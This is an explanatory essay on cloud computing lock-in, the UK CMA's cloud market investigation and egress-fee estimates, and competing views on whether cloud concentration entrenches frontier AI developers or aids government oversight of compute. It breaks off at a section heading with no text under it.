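# Cloud Lock-in, Frontier AI Developers and External Oversight

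## Cloud services, lock-in and frontier training

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software tools over a network from a company that owns the data centres. Businesses in most sectors use it, as do most companies that develop artificial intelligence. Cloud lock-in occurs when a customer stays with its provider because leaving would cost more than a better offer elsewhere is worth.

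The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition regulator, investigated the cloud market from October 2023 to July 2025. According to the CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025), fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year. Some writers on AI policy go much further, arguing that lock-in helps keep the training of the most capable AI models in the hands of a few companies, known as frontier developers, and that this makes it harder for outsiders to check those companies. These outsiders are mainly regulators and independent evaluators, meaning people outside a developer's control who test its models' abilities, risks or safeguards.

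### What a cloud provider sells

A cloud provider fills data centres with servers and lets customers use them on demand. One physical server can serve many customers at once because software divides it into "virtual machines", each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system.

Providers sell cloud services in layers, which the CMA's *Competitive landscape working paper* (2024) distinguishes by how much the customer controls. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is raw processing, storage and networking; the customer chooses the operating system and manages its own programs and data. Platform as a service (PaaS) adds tools for building and running applications; the provider manages the operating system and ready-made components, while the customer manages the application. Software as a service is the layer above both and provides finished applications such as web-based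 email. The CMA left this layer outside its investigation.

With IaaS, a retailer that needs a database rents a virtual machine, then installs and maintains the database program itself. With PaaS, it uses a database that the provider runs, and its programmers write code for that provider's own interface. PaaS saves work at the start, but it may make switching providers harder. Other providers rent out similar virtual machines, but they may not offer a database with the same interface.

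Accelerated compute is computing on specialised AI chips. Developers cannot feasibly train large models on the ordinary processors in most servers because the models and training data are too big, according to the CMA's *Provisional decision report* (2025). They use graphics processing units (GPUs), a market that Nvidia leads, or chips designed by cloud providers, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. The CMA concluded that customers cannot substitute accelerated compute for ordinary compute, and that its buyers are few and mostly AI developers. A regulator's findings about banks and retailers therefore do not necessarily apply to a company that rents thousands of GPUs.

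### The main providers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened the market in 2006, with infrastructure that Amazon had first developed for its shops. Microsoft Azure followed in 2010 and Google Cloud in 2011. These three are known as the "hyperscalers". UK customers spent £10.5 billion on IaaS and PaaS in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. The CMA found that the top 1% of customers accounted for over half of providers' UK revenue.

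The CMA's 2025 decision gives market shares as ranges for a market covering the UK and the European Economic Area (EEA). Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reported more recent worldwide estimates by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm.

| Provider | CMA: IaaS, UK and EEA, 2024 | CMA: PaaS, UK and EEA, 2024 | Haranas: cloud infrastructure, worldwide, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
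| AWS | 30–40% | 10–20% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% | 19% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% | 16% |

The last column can't be read as an update of the other two because it covers a different territory and because Synergy also counts privately hosted clouds and generative AI services, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Infrastructure Services*. Much of the recent spending has gone to generative AI. Worldwide spending reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier.

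Below the big three, Oracle and Alibaba each had 4% of that worldwide market. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in 2026, had 3%. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and CoreWeave, a "neocloud" (a newer provider that mainly rents out AI chips), each had 2%. SpaceX and Anthropic entered Synergy's top ten for the first time, so at least two frontier developers now sell services in the market where they also need computing.

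### Why a provider discounts first and charges more later

Economic research on lock-in predates the cloud. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that switching costs arise when a buyer has made an investment in its current seller that it would have to repeat with a new one. His examples include closing one bank account to open another and learning a different software package. For a cloud customer, the investment is mostly code, staff skills and stored data.

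Suppose it costs each of two providers, A and B, £100 a year to serve a customer who needs two years of service, and switching providers would cost the customer £30 in staff time and rewritten code. If A has the customer in the second year, B cannot charge less than £100 without a loss, so leaving A would cost the customer at least £130. A can therefore charge up to £130 and make a £30 profit. Both providers expect this profit in the first year, so each will cut its opening price to £70 to win the customer, who pays £70 in the first year and £130 in the second.

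That comes to £200, exactly what it would have paid with no switching cost. Klemperer calls this pattern "bargain" followed by "rip-off", and in the simplest models, as here, the two cancel out. A high price for a settled customer is therefore weak evidence of harm by itself. One also has to know what the customer got at the beginning.

Klemperer adds that most models do not produce such a neat result. One reason is that a provider that loses the first contest may still profit later. If it can expect £10 in the second year from winning other customers who can move cheaply, winning the first contest is worth only £20 more than losing it. The bidding then stops at £80, and the customer pays £210 over the two years.

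A second problem is that switching costs can keep a customer with the less efficient provider. If B finds a way in the second year to do the work for £80, moving would cost the customer £110, including the £30 switching cost. A can keep the customer by charging slightly less than £110, even though the work costs A £20 more than it costs B. B can win customers only if its costs are more than £30 below A's. Switching costs therefore obstruct a newcomer that needs its rivals' customers to reach a workable size.

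Switching costs may benefit other newcomers. If a provider must charge old and new customers the same price, having many existing customers gives it a reason to keep that price high, and an entrant can undercut it among buyers who have not yet chosen a provider. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, found that switching costs can therefore encourage small-scale entry, while discouraging sellers from competing for one another's customers. A market that grew by 55% in a year presumably has a lot of uncommitted business, and the rise of the neoclouds at least fits this part of the theory.

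The "rip-off" also requires a contract that leaves future prices or quality open, since a seller that has fixed both for the whole period cannot raise the price once the customer has settled in. A small firm that pays list prices month by month is exposed to such increases, while a developer that signs for several years at an agreed rate avoids much of this risk, at least until renewal. Klemperer wrote in 2005 that little of the evidence on whether switching costs raise profits was convincing, though a few laboratory experiments suggested that they do.

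Five practices in the cloud market bear on the numbers in the example. Egress fees, charged for moving data out of a provider's cloud, add directly to the £30. So do technical differences between clouds' features and interfaces, because a customer who switches has to rewrite code and retrain staff. Under a committed-spend agreement, the customer gets a percentage discount for promising a minimum spend over several years, which makes it less attractive to move some work elsewhere. Cloud credits, which are free or prepaid use that a provider gives to win customers, often start-ups, correspond to the £70 opening price. Under Microsoft's licence terms, software such as Windows Server can cost more to run on rival clouds. The CMA found that egress fees, technical barriers and Microsoft's licensing harm competition, but it found no harm at present from credits or committed-spend agreements.

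### What a frontier training run needs

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by running a vast amount of text, code and other data through the model and repeatedly correcting its errors. The work is too large for one chip, so developers spread it over thousands. Because the chips have to exchange results constantly, developers want them close together on a very fast network.

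The quality of the chips matters as much as the number. The CMA cited an estimate from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that building a model on older chips costs at least 33 times as much as building it on the best ones. It also cited a report that OpenAI had trained its GPT models on a system of 25,000 GPUs, a figure now well out of date. A site with that many chips needs memory, networking equipment, cooling and a large, steady supply of electricity.

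The developer has to supply the data and needs staff who can keep a machine of this size running and know what to train on it. A developer with such staff can also do without much of a cloud provider's management software. Neoclouds often rent out "bare metal", meaning servers with little or no such software. The CMA thought this most attractive to small, expert customers such as AI start-ups, which can manage the machines themselves and would rather not pay for extra tools. These customers should also have less code to rewrite when they leave.

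Developers get their computing in three main ways, and often combine them.

Most developers rent computing power because building their own infrastructure is expensive and complicated, and the amount of computing that models need changes too fast to plan for easily. They can rent at on-demand prices or sign a supply agreement, usually for one to three years, at a lower rate. The CMA listed thirteen developers that bought accelerated compute from cloud providers, eight of them with two providers each. The list was only illustrative, and some of the eight had switched providers while others used both at once. Either way, these developers do not look much like the 99% of cloud customers who do not switch.

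Some frontier AI developers enter a partnership with a cloud provider. The provider gives the developer cheaper or preferential computing, and in return gets preferential or exclusive access to the developer's models, which it can use in its own products or sell to its cloud customers. Some partnerships also give the provider a share of profits, or voting or consultation rights. The best known are Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. Such a contract ties the two companies together more closely than an egress fee could, and is separate from the switching costs that ordinary customers face.

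The last option is for developers to build their own computing infrastructure. Meta has done this and cut back on cloud computing for AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models and run clouds, so they can train on their own machines. Organisations that can't afford to build may be able to use public supercomputers.

### The four links

The argument that cloud lock-in concentrates frontier AI and weakens outside scrutiny needs four things to be true.

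1. Lock-in exists. Very low switching fits this, but it also fits contentment, which is how the cloud providers explained it to the CMA. The case for lock-in has to show that customers stay because of the costs of leaving.

2. Lock-in binds frontier developers, or else their customers. A developer might find that it cannot leave its provider. Or the developer might be free while the businesses that would buy its model are not: the hyperscalers sell access to AI models through their own platforms, and a firm that is stuck on one cloud may simply take what that cloud offers. In 2025 the CMA found that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud, and expected the role to grow.

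3. Lock-in, and not something else, keeps the frontier small. The obvious rival explanation is the price of chips, power and skilled staff. If that is the real barrier, then easier switching would leave the frontier about as small as before, whatever a small frontier does to scrutiny.

4. A small frontier weakens outside scrutiny. With few developers to choose from, evaluators who need access to a model may have to accept the terms on offer, and governments may hesitate to offend a company they depend on. On the other hand, a regulator with five companies to watch has an easier job than one with fifty.

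## Three views of what cloud lock-in does

Writers broadly agree that a handful of companies run most of the cloud and that few companies train frontier models. They disagree about how far the first fact explains the second, and about whether more frontier developers would be a good thing. Their positions fall roughly into three views, though hardly anyone holds one in full. The entrenchment view is that control of the cloud shields a few developers from competition and outside scrutiny. The cost view is that few companies train frontier models because training is expensive and rewards scale, and that the cloud market itself is competitive. The oversight view is that concentrated computing helps governments because it leaves them fewer places to watch.

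### The entrenchment view

The most detailed version comes from two American law professors, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the AI industry into four layers, with chips at the bottom, followed by cloud computing, models and applications. Each layer depends on the ones beneath it. In their example, when someone asks ChatGPT for a joke, the application calls on an OpenAI model, which runs in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes. A few companies control the lower layers that all applications rest on, so the industry is less open than the new applications appearing every day make it look.

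Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the cloud layer tends towards a small number of providers even without AI. Data centres and the networks between them are extremely expensive. Customers find it hard to leave because of egress fees and the cost of adapting to another system. Some businesses have said that even a 20% discount would not persuade them to switch, which implies that switching would cost them more than a fifth of their bill. The largest providers also attract more users because programmers write software for the cloud with the most users and become skilled in it.

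Narechania and Sitaraman think lock-in also holds customers that have outgrown the cloud. A start-up has to rent because it cannot afford data centres. Once it is large, it might do better to build its own. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that the top fifty listed software companies could add about $100 billion to their market value by building their own data centres. But according to Narechania and Sitaraman, such companies tend to stay in the cloud because moving is expensive and technically difficult.

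This applies to AI developers only if they need what the cloud companies have. In *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (2024), a report for the Open Markets Institute (OMI), which campaigns against monopolies, von Thun and Hanley argue that the largest technology companies are strong in five things that matter in AI: computing power, data, capital, expertise and an "ecosystem" of existing products to sell through. Training and running large models costs so much, in their view, that an independent start-up can hardly survive without a sponsor. The sponsor is often a cloud provider, so the money and the computing come from the same company. Their examples are the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and the $6 billion that Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. In return, the provider gets privileged access to the start-up's technology, and a company that might have become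 its rival now depends on it.

Start-ups without such a sponsor may then find it harder to get chips. In *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre that Sitaraman directs, cites a US Federal Trade Commission finding that, when chips were scarce, hyperscalers put large companies in which they had invested ahead of smaller start-ups. In *Computational Power and AI*, the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, describes a loop in which developers need more computing as they build larger models, and this gives more market power to the cloud companies, which also build large models.

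A company that controls one layer and competes in the next has a reason to favour itself. Narechania and Sitaraman expect AI companies to repeat abuses familiar from railways and operating systems. A company that sells access to its model while making its own applications could charge outside developers more than its own teams, give its own teams better versions earlier, or refuse to serve a competitor.

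They doubt that open-weight models would change much. Anyone can download such a model, but a business serving it to millions of people still needs a cloud provider. The licence may also restrict use. For example, Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 required the company's approval for any application with more than 700 million users.

The last premise is that economic power turns into freedom from control. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that a few AI companies could gain political influence from their wealth, and influence over what the public reads and hears from their products. They therefore oppose waiting for the technology to settle, since delay gives the companies time to entrench themselves politically too, making weak or no regulation more likely. They don't expect antitrust lawsuits to be enough either, because these take years and deal with one practice at a time. In *Artificial Power*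 (2025), the AI Now Institute argues that nobody can hold the industry accountable to the public without confronting the power of its largest companies. *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, published by Tech Policy Press, gives the example of AWS following Chinese censorship rules to do business there.

These writers also think concentration makes AI worse for its users. If one or two models serve a whole field, their flaws reach every application that uses them. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that competition could produce AI that is less biased and protects privacy better, because customers may prefer it. Von Thun and Hanley warn that concentration would leave people with fewer options that put privacy and safety first.

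Accountability here mainly means accountability to governments and the public. To cover independent evaluators, the argument must also include the premise that a developer with few rivals can decide who tests its models and on what terms, because customers and governments that dislike those terms have few alternatives.

To address the problems it identifies, OMI proposed in *Engineering the Cloud Commons* (2025) that governments regulate cloud computing as they do electricity or telecommunications. A dedicated regulator would audit and stress-test the providers and require them to make their services work with one another and serve everyone on fair terms. The largest technology companies would have to sell their cloud businesses. Governments would buy less from the three dominant providers and pay for some public computing for users such as researchers and start-ups.

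### The cost view

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) start their explanation with developers' costs. Training a large model is very expensive, adapting it to a particular use costs much less, and each answer costs little. Training costs the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million, so a developer with more users has a lower training cost per user. The same model can also copy-edit text, plan a holiday and look for errors in code, which spreads the training cost over many industries.

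Developers also have a reason to keep spending more on computing. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regularities that predict how much a model's performance will improve with more computing, and these make the extra spending less risky. Korinek and Vipra report that over 15 years the computing used for frontier models grew about fourfold a year, and spending on it about threefold.

A made-up example shows why this could shrink the frontier. Suppose customers pay AI developers £10 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend £1 billion a year on training to stay at the frontier. At most ten developers of equal size can then break even. If the training bill triples the next year and the £10 billion doubles, there is room for six. After another year like that, there is room for four. The number would fall even if customers could switch developers, and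 developers could switch cloud providers, at no cost.

Korinek and Vipra call this a growing force towards natural monopoly, meaning an industry in which one company can supply everybody more cheaply than several could. The force weakens if the market grows as fast as training costs, and they do not know which will grow faster.

They add two more advantages for the leaders. Skilled researchers want to work where there is plenty of computing and other skilled researchers, so a newcomer often has to pay more to hire them away from the leaders. And a developer whose models help it write code and do research can build its next model faster. If progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the leader's advantage could keep growing.

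On the other hand, Korinek and Vipra saw "fierce competition" among developers in November 2024. Sixteen developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people choose the better of two models' answers. The top two models were 37 points apart, which means people would be expected to prefer the higher-ranked model's answer only about 55% of the time. Many observers thought that developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the top three models. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that the frontier was open to anyone willing to spend enough.

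The other half of the cost view is that the cloud market works well, a claim defended mainly by the companies that the CMA investigated. When the CMA published its decision in 2025, a Microsoft spokesperson told ITPro that the industry had "never been so dynamic and competitive" (*‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*). AWS told ITPro that the CMA had disregarded "clear evidence of robust competition", and that intervening would undermine investment that had already benefited hundreds of thousands of UK businesses.

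Portuese (2025), in *The Regulation of the Cloud Market in the UK*, makes the case at greater length in response to the CMA's provisional report. Portuese runs a competition research centre at George Washington University and consults for Compass Lexecon, an economics consultancy. Portuese points out that UK cloud revenue was growing fast, that customers told the CMA they were getting quality and innovation, and that Microsoft described itself as in a race to invest. On this reading, Microsoft may be large because it meets customers' needs. Common technical standards would make switching easier, but they could also freeze the design of a technology that is still changing. Portuese thought the CMA had given AI too little weight, and that new rules might deter AI companies from setting up in the UK.

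The two halves have different authors, and the first does not depend on the second. AWS and Microsoft were defending their ordinary cloud business to a regulator and did not explain why few companies train frontier models. Korinek and Vipra call the market for AI chips highly concentrated, so they do not claim that everything upstream of the models is competitive.

Korinek and Vipra also give two reasons why a cloud provider and a developer might reasonably tie themselves together. First, if two separate companies each add a profit margin, customers may pay more than they would to a single company. Second, the provider may face what economists call a "hold-up problem". A data centre built around one developer's needs is of little use to the provider if that developer leaves, so the developer could later demand better terms. Fearing this, the provider might not build without a long contract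 or a share in the developer. What looks like lock-in may therefore be necessary for the computing capacity to exist.

### The oversight view

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argue that a government can learn little about who is building powerful AI by tracking data and algorithms, because both are easy to copy and hide. They consider computing more promising to track because it requires physical machines.

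They name four properties that make it useful. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning a seller or a government can keep them from a particular user, which is hard to do with a published idea. Computing is quantifiable, so a rule can refer to a number of chips or an amount of calculation. And very few companies make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so a government has few suppliers to deal with.

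Sastry and colleagues see three uses for these properties. Governments could learn who is training large models and where. They could steer computing towards purposes they want to encourage, for example by paying for academic researchers' access. They could also enforce rules, in the extreme case by cutting off a developer that breaks them. Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, so a provider may know something about a training run that the authorities do not.

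The case for a small number of developers is similar. A regulator needs staff who understand frontier models, and such people are scarce and expensive. If there are only a handful of developers, it can get to know each one well. Narechania and Sitaraman, writing from the entrenchment side, suggest that a regulator worried about biased AI might do better to regulate the companies that make the models than the many applications that use them.

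There is also a safety argument for this view. Korinek and Vipra warn that competition may push developers to "cut corners on safety research" to get ahead. They also note that letting anyone download a model greatly helps competition, but would no longer be acceptable if the model posed severe safety risks. They write that governments might then have to give up some of the benefits of competition to keep people safe.

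Lock-in matters only indirectly in this view. Sastry and colleagues are most interested in concentration in chips, where the difficulty of leaving a cloud hardly matters. Lock-in helps oversight only to the extent that it keeps AI work on the machines of a few known providers, and someone could hold the oversight view and still want ordinary businesses to be able to switch clouds for free.

### Concessions and changes of position

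Each side accepts much of what the others say. Narechania and Sitaraman write that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly, and that the efficient number of large models may be quite limited. Von Thun and Hanley say that start-ups turn to cloud providers because of the cost of training. So holders of the entrenchment view accept that cost matters, but they believe cloud companies use it to gain control over developers who might otherwise have challenged them.

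Korinek and Vipra come close to the entrenchment view when they discuss contracts. In 2024, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while also developing competing models, and they wrote that Microsoft could use this leverage "to strangle OpenAI". They suggest that regulators look at exclusive deals even when there is no merger, and favour common standards for the interfaces through which businesses use AI models, so that customers can switch developers more easily. They think that if AI came to do any mental work people can do, the companies controlling it could gain unprecedented power, well beyond the economy.

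Sastry and colleagues, who take the oversight view, warn that careless control of computing could threaten privacy, harm the economy and concentrate power, and they want governments to leave small-scale computing alone. Portuese doubts most of the CMA's case but calls reducing or abolishing egress fees at Amazon and Microsoft relatively uncontroversial.

Microsoft complained that the CMA's recommendations left out Google, and OMI unexpectedly made a similar complaint about the EU. OMI's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* welcomed the European Commission's preliminary decision to treat Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers, meaning companies subject to special obligations under the Digital Markets Act. But it warned that leaving out Google would give Google an unfair advantage.

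Korinek and Vipra changed their account of the market more than anyone else here. In a September 2023 draft, they described a market in which one model, GPT-4, was far ahead. By November 2024 they described a crowded market, although they still expected costs to push it towards concentration. The abstract of the version published in *Economic Policy* in 2025 keeps both the fierce competition and the possible tendency towards concentration. They kept their theory even though their description of the market had changed, which suggests that one shouldn't read much into the number of developers in any single year.

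OMI has become more insistent. In 2024 von Thun and Hanley thought that the technology giants had "yet to fully entrench their power" over AI, and called for structural separation (splitting companies up) where necessary. The summary of *Taming the Hyperscalers*, a February 2026 OMI brief by von Thun and Colville, describes a "chokehold" on the European cloud market and calls for a move towards separating Amazon, Google and Microsoft from their cloud businesses. OMI's emphasis has also shifted from start-ups towards Europe's dependence on American companies. When the Commission confirmed the two designations in December 2026, OMI Europe's *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers* called this a major step in the right direction and again asked for an investigation of Google.

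The launch of a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 was awkward for other holders of the entrenchment view. Sitaraman wrote in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that DeepSeek had matched or exceeded the American companies' performance with a fraction of their resources, which might seem to weaken the claim that only those with access to vast computing can compete. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator still argued for regulating the cloud as an industry like electricity or water. *Artificial Power*, published by the AI Now Institute the same year, repeated the institute's 2023 position that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in the largest technology companies.

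### Where they part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the barriers in the cloud market affect frontier developers at all. Narechania and Sitaraman's evidence on switching concerns ordinary businesses, which have years of software and data in one cloud. The evidence about developers instead concerns investments, exclusive contracts and favoured access to chips. If developers can move their training to another provider, or use two at once, the entrenchment view depends on those contracts, and it matters how long they last and whether a developer can renegotiate them once it is successful. Lock-in could also affect a developer through its customers, if they are stuck on one cloud and buy only the models sold there.

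The cost and entrenchment views also differ on what else limits entry. On the cost view, free movement between clouds would barely change the number of frontier developers. On the entrenchment view, it should eventually lead to more of them, or at least more independent ones, because start-ups could refuse bad terms. Both may be partly right, since the cost of training may push a developer towards a cloud provider and the provider's terms may then keep it there. In that case, it would be worth checking whether developers that raised their money elsewhere have ended up freer than those that took it from a cloud provider.

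The effect of a small frontier on outside scrutiny may differ for evaluators, safety and regulators. Evaluators have fewer developers to persuade, but each refusal closes off more of the frontier. For safety, it matters whether buyers reward careful developers, as Narechania and Sitaraman hope, or rivalry makes developers hurry, as Korinek and Vipra fear. A regulator with few companies to supervise may know them better, but may also find them harder to resist.

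The entrenchment view of why the frontier is small is compatible with the oversight view of what a government can do about it. OMI already partly combines the two, since the regulator it proposes would audit and stress-test a few very large cloud providers until governments succeed in breaking them up.

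## Egress fees and technical barriers to leaving a cloud

A business that leaves its cloud provider has to copy its data to the new provider and get its software working there. The old provider may charge an egress fee for the copying, but getting the software to work can cost far more. The CMA concluded that both costs lock customers in. Because so few customers leave, it is harder to establish how much each cost matters.

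Providers usually let customers bring data in for free and charge them for taking it out. According to the CMA's provisional report, AWS, Microsoft and Google used to charge in both directions, and Microsoft said that competition had led providers to drop the charge for bringing data in. This resembles the "bargain" followed by "rip-off" that Klemperer describes. AWS, however, said that outgoing traffic is heavier and so determines how big a network it has to build, and Google said that charging at both ends would bill customers twice. The CMA did not decide between these explanations, because a fee can discourage customers from leaving whatever the reason for it.

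### How the CMA estimated egress fees

The CMA's *Appendix M* estimates what each customer would have paid in egress fees if it had left its cloud provider. The CMA chose not to measure the burden of these fees by what customers actually pay, because low spending could mean either that the fees are too small to matter or that they are high enough to stop customers from moving data at all.

The CMA asked AWS, Microsoft and Google for each UK customer's annual spend and the average amount of data it stored over the year. It multiplied the stored data by the list price for sending data out of London over the public internet, then divided the result by the customer's annual spend. Because a customer pays the fee once but may benefit from its new provider for years, the CMA also spread the cost over three years, the length of a typical contract. It kept the original figure too, since some customers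 have to pay the whole fee from one year's budget.

Suppose a company spends $40,000 a year on cloud services and stores 20,100 gigabytes of data. In a price list that the CMA uses as an illustration, moving the first 100 gigabytes out is free and the next 50,000 cost $0.05 each. The company would pay $1,000 to move all its data, which is 2.5% of one year's spend, or about 0.8% of its spend over three years. If there were no other barriers to leaving, switching to a rival that was 1% cheaper would save money over those three years.

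A second company also spends $40,000 a year but stores 100,100 gigabytes, perhaps because it keeps a lot of video. Its fee is $2,500 for the first 50,000 paid gigabytes and $2,000 for the rest, a total of $4,500. That is just over 11% of its annual spend, or 3.75% a year if spread over three years. The price per gigabyte falls as the volume rises, but the fee is still a much larger share of this company's budget than of the first company's.

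### The results

The CMA published its results in bands and kept the exact figures confidential. For each of the three providers, the average cost to customers of a full switch was 0–5% of annual spend per year if spread over three years. If customers paid the full cost in a single year, the average was 0–5% or 5–10%, depending on the provider. The table shows the share of each provider's customers at different levels of cost in 2022.

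| Egress fee for a full switch, as a share of annual cloud spend | AWS customers | Microsoft customers | Google customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year, spread over three years | 90–100% | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Below 5%, paid in one year | 80–90% | 80–90% | 70–80% |
| 5–10%, paid in one year | 5–10% | 10–20% | 5–10% |

For most customers, then, the fee alone would not outweigh a clearly better offer. But the bands are wide, and the 0 to 5% band covers both an average of 0.3%, which is trivial, and one of 4.9%, which could cancel out a decent discount. The CMA also found that for a minority of customers, at most a tenth, the fee would exceed a threshold somewhere between 5% and 10% of annual spend in each of the three years. A rival would have to beat the current provider by at least that much to cover the fee.

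On average, the smallest customers, who spent between £1,000 and £10,000 a year, faced higher fees relative to their spending than other customers did. This is a little surprising, because providers' free monthly allowances matter most to small accounts. The median customer of this size could send at least a tenth of its data to another cloud each month for free. The mean fee relative to spending was higher than the median, which suggests that some very small customers store a lot of data for what they spend.

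Customers that use two clouds at once may pay egress fees every month. For typical customers spending between £10,000 and £20 million a year, the CMA estimated that sending 20–30% of their stored data to another cloud each month would cost from 0–5% to 10–20% of their monthly bill, depending on their size and provider. For about half of their data, the estimates ranged from 5–10% to 20–30%. Egress fees therefore look like a bigger obstacle to combining clouds than to leaving one.

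### The dispute over the method

AWS and Microsoft objected that many customers negotiate discounts, so list prices overstate the cost. The CMA agreed that discounts would lower its estimates, mainly for the largest customers, but said it had found no robust way to include them. AWS suggested using the average price each customer had paid per gigabyte. The CMA replied that this average depends on how much the customer moved. On the illustrative price list, a company that sends out 200 gigabytes a month pays for only half of them, an average of 2.5 cents per gigabyte, but it would pay almost 5 cents per gigabyte to move 20,000 gigabytes at once.

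A second dispute was over how to average across customers. The CMA counted every customer equally, while AWS and Microsoft wanted to give more weight to those that spend more. Suppose nine small customers spend $10,000 each and would pay 4% of that to leave, and one large customer spends $910,000 and would pay 0.5%. The average is 3.65% if every customer counts equally and about 0.8% if customers are weighted by spending.

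The CMA defended counting customers equally because it wanted to know what customers of different sizes face, and it published separate results by size. Equal counting is the right way to find out how many businesses would struggle to leave. But providers compete for revenue, and large customers bring in far more of it than small ones, so the weighted figure is a better guide to how much revenue egress fees could keep from moving to another provider. The fees look less important on that measure.

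Other choices probably made the CMA's estimates too low. It divided the fee by a customer's whole cloud bill, although the fee matters only for work that involves a lot of data. If the first company in the example above keeps all its data in one application that costs $10,000 a year, the $1,000 fee is 10% of that cost. Customers may also have to copy some data more than once while they run the old and new systems side by side. The CMA thought some errors raised its estimates and others lowered them, and it called their combined effect ambiguous.

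Oracle, a smaller rival of the three main providers, complained that percentages hide the "sticker shock" of a fee that might run to $10 million. The CMA kept the percentages because the significance of $10 million depends on the size of the customer.

The providers' estimates of the cost of leaving were mostly very low. AWS and Microsoft cited a 2017 study for the European Commission, which Microsoft said put the fee for a full switch at about 0.3% of annual operating cost. The CMA gave this little weight because the study had modelled one mid-sized customer and was seven years old. AWS and Google also supplied estimates from customers that had left, but these exclude any customers that stayed because of the fees.

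One provider said that customers using several clouds typically move less than 10% of their stored data between them each month, far less than in some of the CMA's scenarios. The CMA replied that the fees might be why customers move so little. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory that fees deter transfers hard to test, because low data transfer can never count against it. Customers' own accounts and what happened when providers waived the fees are more useful evidence.

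### Rebuilding the software

For a retailer moving its online shop from one cloud to another, transferring the programs it installed itself takes work but is fairly routine.

The harder part is replacing the services the old provider runs, such as the shop's database. The new provider's version may accept different commands or lack a feature the shop relies on, so the programmers have to rewrite and retest the code.

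The shop also depends on an identity system that controls which employees and programs can see customers' records, and on other tools that detect faults and attacks. Each cloud provider has its own way of writing the rules for these tools, so the retailer's staff have to recreate them. A mistake could expose private data or stop the shop from working.

The retailer will probably keep both versions running for a while in case the new one fails, and some requests may then have to travel between the two clouds, which adds a small delay to each. If loading a page takes 50 database requests, one after another, and each takes 10 milliseconds longer, the customer waits an extra half-second.

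Finally, the retailer's engineers may know only the old cloud, so it has to retrain them or hire others. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) finds that the main technical barriers are differences in features and interfaces, and that delay in sending data between clouds, staff skills that do not transfer and a lack of information from providers add to the difficulty.

Customers described much larger moves. One financial institution told the CMA that switching would take 12 months and tie up about 1,000 employees. The CMA's *Appendix N* also reports a large supermarket's estimate that even its simplest systems would take more than a month to move and the most complex more than a year. Another customer planned to move one of its American businesses from Azure to AWS over a period lasting from March 2023 to September 2024. Start-ups can sometimes move in a few weeks.

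Customers can reduce this work in advance by putting their programs in containers, packages that hold a program together with everything it needs to run. They can manage the containers with Kubernetes, open-source software that Google developed and that works on any of the main clouds. AWS told the CMA that customers can run containers almost anywhere once they change some settings. But many customers pay their provider to run Kubernetes for them, and one provider said that such managed systems are harder to move. Customers can also buy tools that work on several clouds, though some then became tied to the company that made the tool.

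Cloud providers also sell products that connect to their rivals' clouds. Microsoft Fabric and AWS Glue, for instance, let customers analyse data held in different clouds, but do not solve the other problems of running software across them. The CMA called the existing remedies a "patchwork" that lowers the barriers only to a limited extent.

### What happened when providers waived the fees

In early 2024, Google, AWS and Microsoft responded to the EU's Data Act, which restricts charges for switching, by announcing that they would waive egress fees for customers that leave. The waivers apply worldwide, so they offer a partial test of whether the fees had been deterring UK customers from leaving.

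The CMA examined the terms as they stood in 2025. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments* reports later changes. Customers had to apply before they moved and normally had 60 days to finish. AWS and Google would waive fees for a customer that moved one whole service, but Microsoft required the customer to close its entire account and refunded the fees only afterwards. AWS and Google based the fee credit on the data stored when the customer applied, so it might not cover data copied twice. No programme covered customers that kept using two clouds.

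AWS said that the 60-day limit was twice what the Data Act prescribes, and that customers could ask for more time. It also argued that the limit stops people from claiming free transfers without leaving. The CMA thought many customers would need longer, which fits the accounts of moves that took months or years.

Few customers used the programmes that waived egress fees. AWS and Microsoft took this as proof that the fees had not been stopping customers from leaving. The CMA considered the evidence inconclusive, because some customers might not know about the programmes, might not meet the conditions or might not yet be reconsidering their provider. Technical barriers could also have stopped customers from switching even without the fees.

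The low uptake of the waivers is stronger evidence than the CMA allowed that egress fees alone were not stopping many customers from leaving a cloud altogether. If many had been ready to leave except for the fee, a waiver should have led a noticeable number to do so within a year, even with awkward conditions. The uptake is weak evidence about the effect of the monthly fees for using two clouds, because the providers did not waive those.

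### How many customers switch

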